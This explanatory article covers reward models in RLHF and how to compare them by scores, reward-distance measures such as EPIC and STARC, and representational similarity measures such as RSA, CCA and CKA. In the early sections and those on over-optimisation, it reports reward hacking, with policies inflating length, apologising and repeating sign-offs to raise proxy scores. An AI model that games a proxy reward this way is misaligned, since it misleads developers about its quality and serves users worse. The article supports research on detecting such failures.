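# Comparing reward models by their internal representations

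## What a reward model computes and how a policy is trained on it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should reflect how much a person would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. The reward model grades the answers instead, imitating human judgement, and training adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

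Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred in a pair. Two reward models can be equally accurate and still reward different things. Suppose both pick the preferred response in 70 per cent of pairs, but one also adds points for an apology. If few test responses contain apologies, this barely affects its accuracy. During training, however, responses that apologise score a little higher than the rest, so each update makes apologies a little more likely, and after enough updates the policy apologises for everything. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model had come to score apologies highly, the policy's answers filled up with them, and the training run collapsed.

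Length is the more common problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models against a popular public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The larger model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but its average answer grew from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343. The smaller model also improved on that benchmark, but on a second one, AlpacaEval, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. The larger model didn't need the extra length to improve. When the researchers multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as answers grow, it reached 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers of 1,178 tokens.

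A reward model computes many intermediate results before it outputs a single score, so researchers have asked whether those results would reveal such habits earlier than the scores do.

### From language model to reward model

The pipeline took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers until it follows instructions. This fine-tuned model is the starting checkpoint.

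Inside, the model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in vectors from the layer below and computes a new one, and such a vector is called a hidden state. Its length depends on the model: 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Normally an output layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers copy the starting checkpoint, remove that output layer and attach a reward head, which is a linear layer with a single output. It reads the last layer's hidden state h at the final token, where the network has the whole prompt and response behind it, and computes

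r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a single number. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the head adds 4,097 parameters to a network of about seven billion.

The vector w is the reward direction. Any change in h, which has 4,096 dimensions, splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to it, and only the part along w changes the score. Two responses can therefore have very different final hidden states and receive the same score. In earlier layers, however, a difference in any dimension may still affect the score, because later layers can turn it into a difference along w.

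### The loss, and what it leaves open

The training data are preference pairs. Each contains a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the annotator chose and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability that a person prefers y⁺:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

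The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the chosen response scores one point higher, the probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. The loss falls to 0.05 if the chosen response leads by three points and rises to 1.31 if the rejected response leads by one. Training normally updates the whole network to reduce this loss, so the hidden states change as well as the head.

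Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, whether or not it is the reason people chose them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which features reward models pick up. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, so that for every pair they could compare models that had seen it with models that had not. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple correlates of preference, such as length and whether the response complied with the request. In one of the two datasets, where 21 different language models had written the responses, the strongest predictor of a reward model's behaviour was which model had written which response. The reward models had evidently learned to recognise the language models' writing styles. A reduced rerun with a larger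 reward model led to the same conclusions.

The loss also leaves something undetermined. It depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x, and the constant cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The constant can be different for every prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* A reward model that gives two answers to a cooking question 5 and 3 fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them 105 and 103, and the second model might put all its answers to a legal question near −40. More preference data of the same kind will not settle the matter. (Scale is different. Doubling every score leaves accuracy alone but makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, which changes the loss.)

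With a linear head, the term b cancels and the difference in scores is w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the final hidden states of the two responses. Liu and colleagues explain that if the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting w amounts to logistic regression on these within-prompt differences. Anything the two hidden states share, including most of what the network encodes about the prompt, drops out of the loss.

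Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable until someone fixes the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues fix it during training with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards opposite sides of zero. The offset can also be fixed after training by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's responses average zero. This shift removes one overall constant but leaves differences between prompts. Reward models trained on labels for single responses ("factual", "toxic") do not have an arbitrary offset.

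### Training the policy

A second copy of the starting checkpoint keeps its output layer and becomes the policy. At each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of the others. In their dialogue experiments, Huang and colleagues used 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and the baseline for each response was the average score of the other seven. Subtracting this baseline cancels any offset C(x). The reward model usually stays fixed during this training.

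Most developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting checkpoint. The quantity to maximise is then

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting checkpoint)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the checkpoint's probability for it. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy moves to text that the checkpoint would rarely produce. The per-prompt offset is harmless here too, since it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does.

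The penalty keeps the policy near text that the checkpoint would plausibly generate. It does not correct the reward model's errors, and a strong penalty also blocks real improvements.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. No weights change, but the selection shifts the distribution of answers towards higher scores. Researchers can calculate the resulting KL divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

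In the textbook account, the policy and reward model start as copies of one checkpoint. But developers can also use an existing reward model, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, and that model may come from a different family. The Qwen3 policies that doubled their answer length, for example, were trained against a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The hidden states of two such networks may differ in length, which rules out comparing them by subtracting one from the other.

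### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. It stands in for the gold reward, which is a better measure of the intended goal. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Some definitions are narrower. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), requires that the intended objective get worse.

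In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward hack in a deployed product. They trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message. Users often leave hearts when they end a conversation warmly. A policy trained with a high weight on this reward drew 28 per cent more hearts from users in a live test, but the researchers found that optimizing too hard for the reward produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts had become a less reliable proxy for user satisfaction, and the variant with the most weight on hearts also lost the most on a separate helpfulness score.

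Sometimes the training data do not show that a policy will come to favour a particular format. Eisenstein and colleagues found that roughly 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in one preference dataset were lists. After reinforcement learning, most of their policies wrote about half of their answers as lists.

Gold reward is hard to measure because human judgements are expensive and an experiment needs many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at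 d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d).

In the same experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The reward stopped rising sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The design is also limited because the gold reward model is itself a network with quirks, so the curve strictly shows only that the scores of two networks move apart.

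Later work has tied the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the checkpoint gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring the formula's constants, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a tenth.

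### Which models researchers compare

To compare two networks internally, researchers feed both the same fixed list of prompts and responses and record a hidden state for each input at a chosen layer. These vectors form the rows of a table, which is the network's representation of those inputs. A similarity measure takes the two networks' tables and returns one number for how alike they are.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of 25 reward models whose test accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Those models still disagreed after a policy had trained against one of them. If differences between two models' hidden states predicted this disagreement, a developer could detect it without training a policy.

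A reward model can also be compared with the policy trained on it. The two may start with identical layers, but the reward model then learns to rank responses while the policy learns to write them, and the policy receives only scores from the reward model. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the reward model's internal organisation the policy ends up sharing.

The remaining comparison is between a model and earlier versions of itself. The change in a model's hidden states over training is called representational drift. Some researchers hope that an unusual amount or direction of drift would reveal reward hacking while training is still running. This would be useful outside the laboratory, where there is no gold reward to plot but anyone training a policy can record its hidden states.

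## What scores alone reveal about two reward models

The easiest way to compare two reward models is to give both the same responses and compare their scores. This requires no access to hidden states. A comparison that uses hidden states is worth the extra effort only if it reveals more than the scores do.

### Accuracy and rank correlation

Developers usually start with a preference benchmark such as RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response. Its leaderboard ranks reward models by accuracy, which measures how often each model agrees with the labels but gives little information about how often the models agree with each other. Two reward models that are each right on 70 per cent of pairs can disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 60 per cent of them, if they have no mistakes in common.

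Accuracy also depends on who wrote the responses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models and varied how much of the training data came from the policy they planned to train. The reward model trained only on that policy's responses was right on 66.0 per cent of pairs written by the policy and 63.0 per cent of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The one trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 58.7 per cent of the policy's pairs and 76.2 per cent of UltraFeedback's. The second model would rank far above the first on a benchmark of existing pairs, although it is less accurate on the responses it would score during policy training.

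Rank correlation compares the two models directly. Kendall's τ is the number of response pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0.6 means the models agree on 80 per cent of pairs. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks of the scores. Both should compare only responses to the same prompt, because the arbitrary offset C(x) affects how responses to different prompts rank against each other.

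### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a distance between rewards that is small when the two would train similar policies. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but favour opposite behaviour.

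Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They designed it for settings such as robotics, where an agent in state s takes an action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state, is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. When the discounted rewards are summed, the amount added for entering each state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Only the amount subtracted for the starting state remains, and no policy can change where it starts.

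EPIC begins by converting each reward function to a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The first two terms in the bracket cancel any shaping at s′ and s, and the last cancels a constant shift. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

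D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so EPIC does too. EPIC also ignores shaping, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes all three kinds of change as policy-preserving.

The formula becomes much simpler for a chatbot. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends there, so every term with γ drops out:

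C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − average of r(x, Y) over responses Y to prompt x

Shaping now only adds the same offset to a model's scores for every response to a prompt. One computes the distance by sampling several responses to each prompt, subtracting each model's average score for that prompt to remove the offset, and correlating the two models' remaining scores.

Suppose one model scores three answers to a cooking question 5, 3 and 1, and three answers to a legal question 2, 0 and 4. A second model scores the same cooking answers 105, 103 and 101, and the same legal answers −40, −42 and −38. The raw scores correlate at only 0.31, which gives a distance of 0.59. After subtracting each question's average, both models have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for the cooking answers and 0, −2 and 2 for the legal answers, so the distance is zero. Raw scores can also make two models look too similar. Gleave and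 colleagues show that a large offset shared by both models pushes the raw correlation towards 1, however differently the models judge the answers.

These offsets are large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on RewardBench, scoring responses from 1 to 20. On the reasoning questions, the variance across the ten models averaged 4.71 for the accepted response's score but only 0.09 for the accepted score minus the rejected score, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from offsets. On the ordinary chat questions, the variance fell only from 4.22 to 2.37, so the models also differed in how much higher they scored one response than the other. The safety questions (5.56 to 1.56) and the harder chat questions (4.95 to 0.80) were in between.

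EPIC's indifference to scale needs more care in RLHF, because of the KL penalty. If c is a positive constant, then

c·r − λ·KL = c·(r − (λ/c)·KL)

so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Two reward models at distance zero will train the same policy only if the developer adjusts λ to match.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, which is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If a policy is optimal for reward B, its regret under reward A is at most

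16K · ‖A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the overall size of reward A. The weak point is K, which must be large enough to cover how much more often the optimal policies produce any transition than the test data do. If a trained policy gives some answer one time in ten, and that answer makes up one in a million of the test responses, K is at least 100,000 and the bound is useless.

EPIC draws states at random, so it evaluates rewards on steps that cannot happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward can take almost any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) found that this can put reward models in the wrong order. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC placed a model trained on preferences slightly closer to the true reward than a model trained by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained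 on the preference model earned 32.8 and the policy trained on the regression model earned 82.3. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment, and it ordered the two correctly. For a chatbot, the equivalent of teleporting would be scoring a pie recipe as an answer to a legal question, so the average for a prompt should use responses that a policy might plausibly write to it.

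STARC has the strongest theoretical guarantees. It puts each reward function in a standard form, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. EPIC gives neither bound when regret is measured relative to the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

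Little of this advantage applies to single responses. The extra differences that STARC removes concern the states an action might lead to, and no states follow a complete response. In one version of STARC, the standard form is again the score minus the prompt's average. The theorems also assume a distance computed over every state and action, which is easy with 32 states and four actions. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 ten-token responses, so anyone comparing reward models has to sample. Sampling adds noise. In another robot-arm test, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was zero.

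### The policy leaves the test set

Gleave and colleagues designed one reward function to defeat these methods. In a maze task, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. On data from an agent moving at random, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of the best learned reward model. The agent had rarely visited the spot, so the difference there barely affected the distance. But a policy trained on this reward function earned −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

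Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in ordinary reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds to produce the 25 reward models per size whose accuracies barely differ. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 per cent on chatbot dialogue.

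The researchers then used the models for best-of-n sampling. The table gives how often two of the largest reward models chose the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several of 64 summaries may be about equally good, but the scores show that some is not. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the reward model that chose them. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and those from other runs at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model from another run did the scoring. The loss was about a fifth for the smallest reward models, so using larger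 ones did not reduce it.

Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average Spearman correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run.

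The reward models all had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data. Something in the pretrained networks still affected which unfamiliar responses scored well. This effect was not visible in accuracy on familiar responses, which is a good reason to look at hidden states.

The same experiments also show that comparing two reward models will not reveal a flaw they share. Averaging the scores of five models from different pretraining runs did not stop policies from exploiting errors that all five shared. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

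### The same ranking can train a policy at different speeds

Two reward models that rank every response identically can still affect training differently, because the gaps between scores affect how quickly the policy changes. Razin and colleagues study this using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

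To test this, they used a strong public reward model as the ground truth. They then made a copy that kept its scores in the same order but moved them closer together, so the copy was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. Their five trained reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ranked at most 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own outputs. Training on the perfectly accurate copy nevertheless raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the ground truth itself.

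After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

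Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly but give another's nearly equal scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. A comparison of two reward models should therefore include responses from the policy they will train. A developer can estimate the variance without hidden states by scoring a few responses to each prompt.

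### What more varied inputs can expose

Many of these failures come from testing too narrow a range of inputs, so the obvious remedy is to widen it. This worked in the maze when Gleave and colleagues mixed random moves with an expert's. The agent often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, so the data covered more of the maze, and the EPIC distance of their deceptive reward rose from 0.017 to 0.397.

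When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

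Two reward models from the same developer gave very different scores. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because such words often appear in rejected training examples. A developer could easily miss these low scores on a benchmark of ordinary conversations.

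Kendall's τ was positive for every pair of the ten models but varied widely. Models with similar RewardBench rankings tended to order the tokens similarly, so benchmark results give some indication of how alike two models are. The base model explained a little more of the variation in τ, which suggests that reward models inherit some of its biases. Together, the two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation.

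A policy normally writes answers much longer than one word, but testing every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as length increases. Covering all two-token answers would require more than 16 billion scores, even for the smaller vocabulary. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues had to search for high-scoring examples instead.

Still, they found these differences without comparing hidden states. To improve on scores, an internal comparison has to reveal differences that scores miss on equally varied inputs, or reveal them earlier, before anyone has trained a policy that writes the responses that expose them.

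The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues could be used to test this. Each set of 25 models contains 300 pairs. For every pair, a researcher could measure how well the scores correlate on ordinary responses and how similar the hidden states are on the same responses, then train policies and measure how much the two reward models disagree about the policies' responses. The internal measure would be useful if it improved the prediction of that disagreement. It would also have to predict disagreement better than simply knowing whether the two models share a pretraining run. Fifty of the 300 pairs do, and those pairs disagree less on average. A measure that only detected shared pretraining would therefore predict disagreement fairly well, but the developer could get the same information from the training records.

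## How RSA, CCA, SVCCA and CKA turn activations into a similarity score

Testing whether hidden states predict disagreement between reward models requires a score for how similar two models' hidden states are. Subtracting one set of hidden states from the other rarely works, even when they have the same length, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a network trained from different random weights. Four common measures, RSA, CCA, SVCCA and CKA, avoid this problem, but they can give very different scores to the same pair of models.

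### Collecting the hidden states

Every measure starts from a table of hidden states for each model, taken at a chosen layer, with one row per text (a prompt followed by a response) and one column per neuron. For n texts, the first model's table X is n × p and the second model's table Y is n × q. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same text, and the measures require no other link between the tables. The researcher then centres each column by subtracting its average, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations does not change the score.

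A text has many tokens, so the researcher also has to choose which token's hidden state to record. For a reward model, the natural choice is the final token, because the reward head takes its hidden state as input. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens. The average depends less on which token comes last, but it includes hidden states that the reward head doesn't use. Both options give one row per text, which is useful when the models come from different families. Their tokenisers may split the same text into different tokens, which would leave some rows unmatched in a token-by-token comparison.

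The choice of texts also affects the result. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open language models on four sets of texts, using the last token of each text. The scores from encyclopedia articles and those from school mathematics problems agreed less well than the others. A similarity score therefore describes two models on a particular set of texts. For reward models, that set should include responses like those a policy will write, for the same reason that a comparison of reward scores should.

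A small example is enough to show how the measures differ. Suppose each model has two neurons in the chosen layer, and the researcher records these hidden states for four responses:

| Response | First model (X) | Second model (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Every column already averages zero. The first neuron might separate a polite response (A) from a rude one (B), and the second an accurate response (C) from an inaccurate one (D). Both models separate both pairs, but the second model puts A and B twice as far apart as the first does.

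### RSA: which texts are far apart

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain recordings with computer models, where nobody could say which unit in the model corresponded to which recorded cell. Their solution was to make comparisons within each system first:

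1. For each model, compute the distance between every pair of rows.
2. Write the n(n − 1)/2 distances as a list, in the same order for both models.
3. Correlate the two lists.

With 1,000 texts, each list has 499,500 distances, one for each pair of texts. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that these distances show which distinctions between inputs a system emphasises and which it plays down.

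The example uses squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between two rows. In the first model, A and B are 4 apart, C and D are 4 apart, and the other four pairs are 2 apart. In the second model, A and B are 16 apart, C and D are 4 apart, and the other four pairs are 5 apart. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.56. C and D are tied for the most distant pair in the first model but are the closest pair in the second.

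Researchers using RSA choose both the distance and the correlation, and these choices can change the score completely. Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, gives exactly 0 for the same squared distances. Switching to cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two rows, gives an RSA score of 1.00, because doubling a row's length does not change its direction. A published RSA score means little unless the researchers say which distance and correlation they used.

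The choice of distance also determines which differences between models RSA ignores. Euclidean distances stay the same when all the hidden states are rotated together or the same vector is added to each. Multiplying every hidden state by 3 triples every Euclidean distance, but the correlation cancels the factor. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used a distance based on the Pearson correlation between rows, and compared the lists by Spearman correlation. This version ignores scale but is sensitive to rotation. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Pearson correlation of −1, but a quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which have a correlation of +1.

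### CCA: what one model can reconstruct from the other

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. The researcher picks a weight for each column of X and adds up the weighted columns, which gives one number per text, and does the same for Y with separate weights. CCA finds the weights a and b that make these two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

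ρ₁ = the largest possible correlation between Xa and Yb

It then finds a second pair of weights whose lists are as correlated as possible with each other but uncorrelated with the first pair's lists, and continues this way until the smaller model has no directions left. The usual similarity score is the mean of all these correlations.

There is no need to search for the weights one pair at a time. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard calculation, in which the correlations are the singular values of the matrix

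S_XX^(−1/2) · S_XY · S_YY^(−1/2)

S_XX and S_YY contain the covariances between neurons within each model, and S_XY contains those between one model's neurons and the other's. The first and last factors rescale every direction to the same variance, so a direction in which the hidden states barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary a lot.

In the example, the first neuron's activations are 1, −1, 0 and 0 in the first model and 2, −2, 0 and 0 in the second. These lists correlate perfectly, and the second neuron's activations are identical in both models, so mean CCA is 1.00. It would still be 1.00 if A and B were a thousand times further apart in the second model.

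Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that another linear map can undo, does not change the CCA similarity score. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), who brought CCA to the study of deep networks in *SVCCA*, considered this an advantage because it allows comparisons between networks whose neurons do not line up. A linear layer that follows, such as the reward head, can always compensate for such a map. If every final hidden state h becomes Ah, replacing the head's weights w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every reward unchanged.

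*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) raised two objections to CCA, which discards the scale of each direction in the hidden states. First, stretching the hidden states may leave a network's current outputs unchanged, but it changes what the network learns next, because gradient descent tends to fit high-variance directions first. Second, the scale of a direction is fairly consistent between networks. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same image classifier from two different sets of random weights, the two networks' hidden states had similar high-variance directions.

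CCA also needs a lot of data. With n texts, every centred column is a list of n numbers that add up to zero, and weighted sums of any n − 1 independent columns can produce every such list. Once a model has n − 1 independent neurons, it is therefore possible to reproduce any column of the other model exactly, and every correlation is 1 whatever the two models have learned. This can happen with as few as three texts and two neurons per model. Kornblith and colleagues proved that the problem affects every similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps.

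For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, CCA would typically give a perfect score on any set of up to 4,097 texts. The largest set that Potter and colleagues used had 1,319. Even with 8,193 texts, about twice the number of neurons, two tables of unrelated random numbers would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.5.

### SVCCA and projection weighting

Raghu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by discarding directions before running CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) has two steps:

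1. In each model, find the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain, and average the correlations.

The researchers regarded the low-variance directions as mostly noise. To support this, they restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to the 25 most important directions that SVCCA found. The classifier remained nearly as accurate without any retraining.

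Morcos and colleagues argued that the plain average was still misleading. They compared networks at various points in training with their final versions and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. Those directions apparently contributed little to the task, yet they counted as much as the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) uses a weighted average instead:

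PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the vector Xaᵢ scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the column of X for neuron j. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two models can change the score. PWCCA is also sensitive to rotation because the formula takes absolute values one neuron at a time.

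Suppose two models each have two neurons. Their first neurons are perfectly correlated and have a variance of 100, while their second neurons are unrelated to anything in the other model and have a variance of 1. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.50. The first neuron accounts for just over 99 per cent of the variance in each model, so SVCCA discards the second and gives 1.00. PWCCA weights the two correlations 10 to 1, which gives 0.91.

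Multiplying the second neuron's activations by ten in both models leaves mean CCA at 0.50 but lowers SVCCA from 1.00 to 0.50, because both neurons now pass the cut. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is unaffected by a linear map only when the map does not change which directions survive the first step. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists SVCCA among the measures unaffected by any linear map.

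Morcos and colleagues used projection weighting and found some signs that internal similarity is related to behaviour. They trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. They also varied network width and found that the distance between two networks of the same width had a correlation of −0.96 with their accuracy on new images. But wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width may explain much of that correlation.

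### CKA: whether the largest directions agree

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed as a replacement. Like RSA, it starts with comparisons between texts. For each model, the researcher multiplies every pair of rows together to get their inner product, which is large and positive when two hidden states lie far from the average in the same direction. The n² inner products form the matrix XXᵀ for the first model and YYᵀ for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. With centred columns, this simplifies to

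CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The simplified formula is useful when there are many texts. For 100,000 texts, XXᵀ has ten billion entries, whereas XᵀY has about 17 million if both models have 4,096 neurons.

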